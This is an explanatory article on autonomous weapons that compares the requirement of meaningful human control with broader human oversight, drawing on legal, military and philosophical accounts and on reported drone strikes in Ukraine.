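# Human oversight as an alternative to meaningful human control, for autonomous weapons and AI in general

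## Autonomous weapons and the demand for a human role

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are old and simple, such as landmines, while the newest are drones whose onboard computers recognise objects in camera images. Since about 2012, campaigners, lawyers and many governments have demanded that people keep a role in what these weapons do, usually called meaningful human control. It requires people to have enough informed influence over a weapon, especially over its use of force, for the result to be attributable to them. Nobody has settled how much influence is enough. Some scholars think control is the wrong requirement, or too narrow, and propose human oversight instead. Under oversight, people and institutions set limits on a system, monitor it, review what it did and correct it, without having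 to direct each of its actions. Ethicists and regulators also call for oversight of civilian AI, so the dispute extends beyond weapons.

### Two definitions

Much of the argument depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) is by two bodies that advise the Dutch government: AIV, the Advisory Council on International Affairs, and CAVV, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law. It sets three conditions. A human decides to deploy the weapon. The weapon then selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, without human intervention. And the human deploys it on the understanding that an attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". The last condition excludes any weapon that an operator can still call off.

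The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, sets no such condition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person has activated it, its sensors trigger the use of force when they detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target), and the close-in guns that protect warships from missiles. It excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already defined, and software that only helps people decide.

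The two definitions differ on the Dutch Goalkeeper, a gun on a frigate that detects and destroys incoming missiles by itself while an operator stands by to intervene. The ICRC counts weapons of this class as autonomous, or as having autonomous modes, but AIV and CAVV say the Goalkeeper is a weapon with autonomous functions, not an autonomous weapon.

The choice of definition affects the argument for oversight. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), makes the fullest case for oversight of weapons and adopts the Dutch definition. One of her reasons for looking beyond meaningful human control is that engineers and soldiers normally understand control as the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and nobody has this capacity once an autonomous weapon is on its way. That follows from her definition. Under the ICRC's definition,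 however, it is false of most autonomous weapons in service, because human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Extending her argument to these supervised weapons requires a further premise, for instance that the operator has too little time to intervene.

Even AIV and CAVV, which wrote the Dutch definition, have found it hard to apply. In 2015 they gave the Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for radar stations, as one of the few operational weapons that fitted it. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they kept the definition but listed the Harpy as semi-autonomous. The change matters because they also urged the Netherlands to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons and to invest in semi-autonomous ones. The Dutch government has noted that states disagree on the definition and on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins. Taddeo and Blanchard's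 *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) found that official definitions stress different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different approaches to the ethical and legal problems.

The weapon has no aims of its own under either definition. Verdiesen says that it has at most executive autonomy, meaning that it can choose the means to a goal that a human has set, as when a drone works out its own route to given coordinates. A human therefore still decides to use force, but the decision comes earlier, when a commander activates the weapon. The ICRC concludes from this that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active.

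### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target. A human in the loop must approve each attack. AIV and CAVV give the example of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a target that a person has selected. Operators can redirect the latest version in flight. A human on the loop can only veto an attack, as with the Goalkeeper. A missile defence engagement may be over before the operator reacts, so the operator may only be able to shut the gun down after a mistake. A human out of the loop can neither approve nor veto attacks once the weapon is running. The crew that launches a Harpy knows what area it will search, for how long, and for what type of radar, but they do not know which radar it will hit and cannot halt the attack.

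That leaves people a good deal of influence even over the Harpy, since they fix the type of target, the area and the duration. The Dutch advisers called this planning stage the "wider loop", and thought it decisive. By 2022 they had given up the loop terms altogether, as no help in the international talks, and preferred a scale of five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
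2. The system suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The system selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The system selects and attacks, but a person can override it.
5. The system does both with no further human involvement.

The second and third levels both have a human in the loop, but the second requires more thought. At that level the human has to compare several candidates, while at the third the human may only have to click to approve a single proposal.

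Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator may approve a target because the system proposed it, or overlook a danger because the system didn't show it. This bias threatens any arrangement that relies on a person's approval or veto, because the person may be present and formally in charge but contribute very little to the decision. AIV and CAVV advised the Dutch government to examine, before buying a system, what its developers have done to reduce this bias.

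### What armed forces use in 2026

Reports of "AI weapons" often fail to distinguish between software that proposes targets, guidance that steers a drone to a target its pilot has picked, and weapons that select targets themselves. Israel's reported systems, Lavender and The Gospel, are in the first category. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, journalists have described them as generating and ranking targets for a human to approve; the Israeli military rejects that account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In both accounts a person decides on the strike, and the software is not a weapon in the ICRC's sense. The obvious concern is automation bias, in which that person relies too heavily on the software's output.

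Guidance of the second sort is now routine on both sides in Ukraine. The pilot marks an object in the camera image and the onboard computer flies the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian model in which the computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. A person still picks the target, so these drones too fall outside the ICRC's definition.

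Weapons that select their own targets have mostly been defensive. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. The war in Ukraine has begun to produce exceptions. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drones had no radio link to the operators. One drone's software picked out an object there, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. According to the Hindustan Times, citing a New York Times investigation, investigators could reconstruct this because the computer in the wreckage was unencrypted and they could read its code. From a distance, such a drone may be indistinguishable from one whose pilot chose the target.

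Another case has been reported in Ukraine, on thinner evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a drone maker's statement that in a test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with orders to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine officially fields no weapons of this kind. Its forces say they keep a human in the loop, though no law requires it, as Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld* points out.

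### Three worries

The first worry is that autonomous weapons behave unpredictably. Whoever activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, and anything that resembles the target profile may set it off. An earlier version of the Red Cross position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), adds that enemies can hack or deceive the system and that it may interact unexpectedly with other weapons. AIV and CAVV compare wars that algorithms might start by accident to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 10 per cent in minutes. They also observe that uncertainty matters less where there are only military targets, which helps to explain why navies have accepted automatic guns for years. The Zaporizhzhia strike is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it first appears, because the drone seems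 to have gone for the sort of object it was meant to find and missed, as piloted drones also do. But its autonomy removed the chance for someone to see people sheltering nearby and break off the attack.

A second objection concerns human dignity, and would hold even if the machines never erred. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that a machine can grasp neither the value of a life nor the significance of its loss, so letting it determine who dies denies the victim's dignity. Humans can feel the weight of killing, and that feeling sometimes stops them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in 2026 that the decision to take life "must remain forever human". Not all ethicists agree. Semafor cites a roboticist who thinks machines would kill more discriminately than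 frightened soldiers, and a philosopher who would spare young people the moral burden of war. The roboticist's point answers the worry about errors better than the dignity objection, because a more accurate machine would still be making the decision to kill. The dignity argument applies to weapons that target people, but gives little reason to oppose a gun that shoots down missiles.

Another reason to demand a human role is accountability, an actor's duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question, judge and impose consequences. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that if an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, nobody can punish the machine, because it does not suffer and lacks the intent that a crime requires. The commander is not directly liable, because he or she did not choose the target. Command responsibility usually fails too, because it requires that the commander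 had the power to prevent or punish the act. They conclude that there is an accountability gap, in which nobody has to give a proper account of what the weapon did. AIV and CAVV deny this. In their view, accountability shifts to the decision to deploy, and a commander who sends a weapon into a situation it does not suit must answer for what follows. The two sides disagree about whether accountability for that earlier decision is enough.

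### How the demand took shape

According to Verdiesen, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued in 2012 that protecting civilians required human oversight of robotic weapons, and feared that people with little or no oversight role would gradually lose their part in the decision-making. "Control" became the favoured word in 2013. That year Article 36, a British campaign group, published a policy paper on the UK's approach to unmanned systems and asked the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". The think tank CNAS (2015) credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to proponents of a ban.

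The term "meaningful human control" was ambiguous from the start. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, notes in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the 2013 paper first treats it as something a government should work out and commit to, then, on the next page, as the test for which weapons to forbid. One of the people behind the paper later explained that the term referred more to processes and rules than to physical control over a weapon, which brings it close to what others now call oversight.

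Diplomats quickly took up the idea of human control. In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. The talks were still going on in 2026. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that spoke of human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 a year later. But their wording varied. Some said "appropriate" or "effective" control, and Poland spoke of "human or institutional oversight".

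Meanwhile, philosophers and policymakers concerned with the ethics of civilian AI had separately proposed human oversight. In 2018 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi called for human oversight procedures to minimise the unintended consequences of AI and compensate for its unfair impacts. In 2019 the European Commission included "human agency and oversight" in its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Verdiesen cites both when she proposes oversight for weapons.

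### The road-clearing example

Her thesis uses one scenario throughout, in which an autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised explosive devices. The aircraft carries surveillance equipment and air-to-ground missiles, and flies itself around the area of operations, avoiding a restricted zone and an electronic warfare threat. Its software recognises faces, people, weapons and explosives, and its programmers have given it several options for engaging when it recognises a threat to the soldiers. The aircraft detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers.

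As far as Verdiesen knew in 2024, all the components existed but nobody had yet fielded a weapon that combined them. She chose an aircraft because armed forces were already using drones in Ukraine and Gaza, while ground robots were mostly still in testing.

The scenario does not specify what is moving, and it could be a fighter with a detonator, a shepherd, or a goat. With a human in the loop, an operator studies the image and approves or refuses a missile, though automation bias may sway the decision if the software has already labelled the movement a threat. With a human on the loop, the operator can stop the attack only in the seconds before the aircraft fires. If the aircraft meets the Dutch definition, no one can call off the attack. Before take-off, people have already made every choice that affects what happens at the rock: which engagement options to program, which area to assign,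 what the software should treat as a threat, and whether to send this aircraft to guard this road.

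## What meaningful human control requires

Whether choices people make before take-off count as control depends on what "control" means. Engineers, officers and social scientists use the word differently.

To an engineer, control is a feedback loop. A sensor measures what a system is doing, a controller compares the measurement with a goal, and the system acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room this way, and the autopilot of the road-clearing aircraft does the same when it steers the aircraft back after wind pushes it off its route. The loop doesn't need a person, so a weapon can be under excellent control in this sense even if nobody has any say over whom it kills.

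Officers control an operation by setting its bounds in advance and adjusting it as events unfold. They control supervised air defences, such as the Goalkeeper, in this way. At least 30 countries had such systems by 2015, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). Commanders set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system, and watch it so that they can turn it off if circumstances change. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, complains that the debate about "fully autonomous" weapons no longer takes account of this kind of military planning.

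In the social sense, control is power over what someone else does. A minister controls a general, and a general controls a pilot, through orders, regulations and the threat of sanctions. These work on people because people can understand orders and fear punishment, but they affect a weapon only through the people who design, buy and launch it.

Accounts of meaningful human control draw on all of these senses, but they differ over who must have control, when they must exercise it, and how much they must know. Two versions of the road-clearing aircraft show these differences. In the first, nobody can call the aircraft off. The second adds an approval step, but the operator approves every strike without thinking.

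### The informed operator

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS, started from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. If a definition of meaningful control ruled out most of those, they argued, it could not identify what is new about autonomy. They were referring to a 2014 statement at the UN talks by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group of experts, which required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. But even a thrown rock cannot be called back, and armies have fought without full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

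They concluded that control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

To show what this excludes, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and must press a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires every shot without knowing at whom or why. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, but combines it with other knowledge to judge whether the shot is lawful and sensible. Several people may share such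 a decision, and if one officer picks the target and another releases the bomb, each is responsible for their own part.

On this account, the road-clearing aircraft could be under meaningful human control even though nobody can call it back. Control lies in the commander's decision to send it, so it depends largely on what the commander knew, such as whether shepherds use that stretch of road, how often the software mistakes a stick for a rifle, and whether anyone has tested it in rocky country. A commander who did not know such things did not have meaningful control. Adding the unthinking operator would not help, because he is in the same position as the person watching the light bulb.

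A commander may know enough to launch one strike but not enough to authorise a dozen over an afternoon. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, is stricter on this point. Roff is a scholar of international relations, and Moyes runs Article 36, the group whose 2013 paper asked for control over "individual attacks". They wrote for diplomats at the UN talks and set conditions for the periods before, during and after hostilities.

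Before hostilities, the people who design and buy the weapon must make it predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gracefully, and its operators should be able to find out why it did what it did. The interface should suit its actual users rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

During hostilities, a human must exercise legal judgement over each attack. Roff and Moyes derive this from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that the drafters expected people to do this for each attack. A general who approves a campaign has therefore not controlled the attacks within it, and a weapon may not start another attack unless a human orders it to. The user must also have accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings, and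 act while that information is still relevant. There must also be some way to intervene in time, though Roff and Moyes allow another system to do so when events move too fast for people.

After hostilities, someone must be held accountable for what happened. Primary responsibility may lie with the person whose action brought the weapon and the target information together, but the organisations that produced the weapon should be accountable too. The prospect of being held accountable is meant to make people more careful beforehand.

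Roff and Moyes acknowledge the weak point, which is that the law does not fix the size of an attack, and one attack can include several strikes on several objects. They fear that autonomous weapons will tempt armed forces to define "attack" so broadly that a single approval covers a whole region, and they want the requirement of human control to prevent that.

The road-clearing aircraft is an example of this difficulty. If guarding the road for a day counts as one attack, the commander's judgement at launch might cover it. But the aircraft is waiting for threats that nobody has identified, so it seems more natural to count each missile as a new attack. In that case nobody has exercised legal judgement over the attack at the rock, and the aircraft is not under meaningful human control, however well informed the commander was. Horowitz and Scharre would not have to draw that conclusion.

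One of Roff and Moyes's two starting premises is that an operator who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a later attempt to combine the various accounts, lists several reasons a person in charge may lack the necessary awareness, including automation bias, too little training to understand the system, and too little knowledge of the place where it is operating.

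### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with the older question of when a person is in control of, and so responsible for, his own actions. They took their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that responsibility requires "guidance control", meaning that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the agent's own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to run into the street to save someone, but can't make himself go, fails to respond to a reason he accepts. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. By contrast, a woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on the coin.

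Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing. They consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

A system under meaningful human control must first track the facts. Suppose that a weapon's software correctly reports no children near a target. The report might be true by luck. Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the software would have reported children if there had been any. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and did it very well. But the program was tracking snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labeled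 a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The system's behaviour must vary with the moral reasons of the people behind it, as well as with the facts. If they would hold fire on learning that the figure behind the rock is a shepherd, the aircraft must hold fire when the figure is a shepherd. If they changed their minds about what justifies a strike, its behaviour would have to change too. No machine does this perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

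The people whose reasons count may be designers, programmers, commanders or legislators, and need not include the operator. The definition leaves open the moral question of which reasons are relevant, so two people who accept it can still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it. A weapon can also meet the definition and still be used wrongly. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, because an unlawful attack suits her, the weapon is doing what she wants for her reasons. It is therefore under meaningful human control, and she is to blame.

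Tracing deals with people who could not have acted well at the critical moment but are responsible for being in that position. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he decided to drink when he knew he would drive. For an autonomous system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in its design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

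The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Programmers might know exactly how poor their software is at recognising weapons but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but thinks the software is far better than it is. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet there is a gap because nobody both knows the limits and feels responsible. A regulation that makes the commander sign for the weapon does not close this gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon, including its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether it can be deactivated at once, and the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can assess all this without much better training.

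On this view, a human pressing a button is not enough for control. In the case of the unthinking operator, the aircraft's software flags a movement and the operator presses the button to fire a missile. He would have pressed it even if the movement had come from a shepherd or a goat, so his approval does not make the outcome more responsive to reasons for holding fire. It does not satisfy the tracing condition either, because he does not understand the system or appreciate his own part in what it does.

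Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a strike can be under meaningful human control even if nobody presses a button to approve it. Suppose the aircraft reliably fires at fighters and spares shepherds, and would act differently under different rules of engagement. Suppose also that the commander who launched it understands its limits and accepts the blame if it errs. Both of their conditions for control are then met. Peter Asaro and others disagree, insisting that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Mark Roorda, who argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control, but they think he assumes too much about what commanders understand.

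If this well-behaved aircraft had an operator who approved everything, the system as a whole would still satisfy both conditions, and the operator would be superfluous. Roff and Moyes would not count this as control, because nobody would have exercised legal judgement over the attack.

In practice the two accounts were closer in 2018 than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the time could not tell civilians from people who only appear to be taking part in armed resistance, and so could not meet the tracking condition on a changing battlefield without supervision. Better technology could reverse that judgement, but it would not satisfy Roff and Moyes, who want a human to apply the law.

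### From the operator to the state

If the relevant reasons can belong to legislators as well as operators, they will sometimes conflict. In 2019 Santoni de Sio and a colleague proposed ranking reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is close to the car's behaviour. Her plan to get home is more distant, and traffic laws and social norms are more distant still. Companies, societies and states often have the more distant reasons, so they can have meaningful control over a system alongside its user.

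They tested the idea on a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time, but not to his more distant aim of arriving safely. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and the car could not detect that he was in no state to take over and slow itself down in response. They concluded that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, provided it makes the system more responsive to the right reasons. One simple rule would be that a system obeys the closest reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. That favours public rules over the user's wishes, and a designer who cared more about individual freedom could choose a different order.

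In this ranking, the unthinking operator's press is the closest reason, the commander's plan is more distant, and the state's rules of engagement are more distant still. An aircraft that fires at every press tracks only the press. Surprisingly, an aircraft that did not fire because the rules protect shepherds would be under more meaningful human control on this account, even though it would be overriding the operator's command.

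Engineers need something more concrete than reasons to design for. In 2023 a larger group of researchers, many of them also at Delft, proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. With the road-clearing aircraft as the example, they come to this:

- **An explicit moral domain.** Its makers and users specify the morally sensitive situations in which it may operate. They might permit it to guard an empty mountain road but not one that leads to a market.
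- **Compatible representations.** The people and the software need compatible pictures of the task and of each other. If the operator takes "threat" to mean an armed person and the software applies it to anything warm that moves, they do not have them.
- **Responsibility in proportion to power.** Nobody should bear more responsibility than his or her ability and authority to control the system warrant. An operator with two seconds to look and no real freedom to refuse should not take the blame for a dead shepherd.
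- **Links to responsible people.** It must be possible to connect what the software does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility, such as the officer who chose the engagement options.

The requirement to match responsibility to power matters most when an operator acts without thinking. It shifts attention from the operator's carelessness to whoever gave him the job, the screen and the time limit.

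### Rules for a treaty

A treaty has to specify what armed forces may do with which weapons. The fullest proposal for such rules comes from Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology. They sketched it in 2019 in *Filling the Empty Box*, where they described the existing requirement of meaningful human control as little more than an empty box. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* gave a longer version in 2021.

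They identify three roles that the human must fill for control to be meaningful. The first is to act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. The second is to be someone a court can hold criminally responsible. The third is to make the decisions about life and death, because a machine is not a moral agent.

No single degree of human control suits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the Dutch "wider loop" too permissive, because a commander who plans a mission cannot foresee what a loitering weapon will encounter hours later. But requiring a human decision for every shot would rule out defences against incoming rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which hardly anyone objects to. They therefore propose rules of the form "if the weapon and its use are like this, then the human must do that". The "if" part covers the weapon's purpose, where it will operate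 and how it works. The "then" part assigns the human a role from a five-level scale, which is adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and closely resembles the one AIV and CAVV use. The strictest roles apply by default, and states may depart from them only by international agreement.

| What the human does | When the 2021 proposal could allow it |
|---|---|
| Selects the target, alone or from several that the software suggests | Always; this is the default |
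| Approves or refuses a target that the software selects | When people chose the target during planning and need only confirm that nothing has changed; or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| Supervises, with the power to veto | When the weapon is purely defensive and fires only at objects such as rockets |
| Nothing after activation | Never, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is clearly the operator's |

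Under the 2019 version, a veto would have been enough for any purely defensive weapon; the later version also requires that the weapon not target people. Loitering, learning or operating in a swarm makes a weapon harder to predict, which counts in favour of the default. Whatever their role, operators must have the training to question the machine's proposals, and designers must let them see what each proposal is based on.

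The British Brimstone missile shows where Amoroso and Tamburrini draw the line. In one mode, it searches for targets by itself inside a box that the operator has marked out. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, but they think the missile in effect chooses among them, and they would not make an exception for it. They point out that a version that worked only this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target. They would, however, accept a salvo of homing missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a human has chosen that line.

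The road-clearing aircraft protects soldiers by attacking people, it looks for targets that nobody has picked in advance, and civilians may use the road. These rules therefore clearly require a human to select each target, and an aircraft that nobody can call off would be unlawful. An operator who approves everything would not satisfy the rules, because approving a target that the software has selected falls short of the default, and someone who never refuses cannot serve as a fail-safe. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) (2025)* also argues for prohibiting weapons with the human out of the loop, but would accept some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

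Amoroso and Tamburrini thus forbid the aircraft that reliably spares shepherds and has a commander who understands it, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could in principle accept. One reason is caution. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may still make a disastrous one that any soldier would have avoided, and it is hard to establish beforehand that it won't. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Better software and testing could weaken that reason. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also require a human, as a moral agent, to make the decision to kill, and no improvement in the aircraft's judgement would meet that requirement.

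## What human oversight is

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to make the decision to kill, but oversight doesn't require that. People often oversee work that they neither do nor direct in detail. A hospital director does not operate on patients and a head teacher does not take every class, but each must make sure that the work is done properly. Most of the concepts scholars now apply to the oversight of weapons come from moral philosophy and the study of government, and have little to do with machines.

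### Seeing to a result

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that to be responsible for a result, a person must have seen to it, because a result can also come about by luck. At a minimum, she must satisfy herself that some process is at work that will produce the result, check from time to time that it is still working as expected, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. Others can carry out the process, but she must supervise it herself.

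On this account, the commander of the road-clearing aircraft could be responsible for what it does without choosing any of its targets. Before take-off, she would have to check that the software can tell a fighter from a shepherd. She would have to check again now and then, perhaps after a software update or the first snow, and ground the aircraft if the software can no longer tell them apart.

Goodin does not say how often an overseer should check, which matters a great deal for weapons. A head teacher who visits a class once a month can correct most of the problems she finds. An aircraft can kill the wrong person in seconds, so a monthly check would reveal the fault only after someone had died. The faster a process can go wrong, and the harder the damage is to undo, the more of the overseer's work has to be done before the process starts.

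### Before, during and after

Madalina Busuioc, who studies European Union agencies, sorts control over a delegated task by when it takes place. Before the work starts, those who delegate the task set the limits within which the other party may act. During the work, they can exercise ongoing control, which is more informal and specifies goals but not particular actions. Afterwards, they gather information, discuss it with the other party and judge whether that party kept to its mandate. Busuioc identifies this last kind of control with accountability.

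If nobody can contact the road-clearing aircraft in flight, nobody has ongoing control over it. The next opportunity for control comes when it lands and people examine what it did.

Formal rules can be a poor guide to how much control there is. In *Accountability, Control and Independence*, Busuioc drew on interviews with senior practitioners and found that ongoing controls left some EU agencies with far less freedom in practice than the law gave them. This makes an agency's conduct harder to judge later, since some of its decisions were in effect someone else's. The same would be true if a commander kept adjusting the aircraft's task during the flight. She would be overseeing the aircraft but would also be a party to whatever it did, so someone else would have to review the mission.

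### Answering to a forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, and may face consequences. The forum is a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement. People often use "accountable" more loosely, to praise institutions that are open, fair or responsive, but Bovens thought this usage too vague to establish whether a particular official is accountable.

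This definition excludes several things that resemble accountability. An army that publishes statistics about its strikes is transparent, but it is accountable for them only if a specific body examines the figures and can demand an explanation. Consulting the public about a new weapon is not accountability either, because nobody is yet judging anyone's conduct. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow. Bovens avoided the word "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting wrongs put right.

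Accountability is a form of control, because officials who expect to be questioned adjust their conduct in advance. But some forms of control don't involve accountability. A general can control a pilot by ordering him to stay out of a restricted zone, whereas accountability requires the pilot to explain to someone why he flew into it.

Bovens was writing about public officials, and his definition doesn't extend to machines, because they cannot owe anyone a justification. Oversight of an autonomous weapon therefore involves both supervising the weapon, by limiting, checking and correcting it, and holding people accountable for how they built, used and supervised it. An accurate record of the flight helps with both, but an army could still do only one of them well. For example, its engineers might fix every fault they find without any court or parliament hearing about the people those faults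 killed.

### Operators and institutions

Operator oversight is oversight by the person who watches a system or checks its outputs while it is in use. Institutional oversight is oversight by bodies such as regulators, courts, parliaments and auditors. Writers on civilian AI often have only the operator in mind. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It focuses on the time when the system is running, because an operator can still act then before a decision takes effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) even contrasts "human" with "institutional" oversight. That wording is a little misleading, since institutions also act through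 people, although they differ from operators in what they can see and when they can act.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight, using the example of hospital software that reads medical scans. In real time, a radiologist corrects an error in the report on one patient. At the systemic level, a designer who tracks the software's results over many patients notices that its performance is drifting and retrains it. At the compliance level, an official uses patients' reports to require retraining. Only the radiologist can catch the error before it harms this patient. But if the software is slightly worse at reading scans of women than of men, only someone who compares many results can find out.

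*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the person who operates an AI system may simply be its user, while someone else oversees it. AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, tend to merge the two roles because they ask the user for permission as they work. The person who wants the job finished then also has to notice when something is wrong.

Institutions also differ in the power they have over those they oversee. In *Holding International Institutions Accountable* (2008), the international lawyer Erika de Wet distinguished three arrangements:

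- **Vertical oversight** runs down a hierarchy. The higher body can formally control the lower one and impose sanctions on it, as a defence ministry can with its own procurement agency.
- **Horizontal oversight** has no superior. The parties take part voluntarily or because a founding document says so, and the sanctions are mostly social pressure and public shaming. Governments that agreed to report to each other on how they test new weapons would be overseeing each other in this way.
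- **Intermediate oversight** has a formal basis, but the overseer does not outrank the body it oversees and often reports to one that does. The severity of the sanctions varies. A national audit office that reports to parliament comes close to this.

Several institutions can examine the same strike. If the road-clearing aircraft killed a shepherd, parliament might question the minister about the policy, a court might try the commander, and an audit office might ask how the ministry had tested the software. Each applies its own criteria and they may reach different judgements, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

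The forums also face the problem of many hands. Programmers, buyers, planners and commanders all contributed to the shepherd's death, and outsiders will find it hard to establish who contributed what. According to Bovens, a forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, call the person at the top to account, blame every member, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He considers the last option morally far more adequate, but it requires the forum to untangle the contributions. Holding the organisation liable avoids that difficulty, but in 2007, according to Bovens, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted that central government could be criminally liable. In most of Europe, a criminal court therefore could not have convicted a defence ministry.

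### The boundary with control

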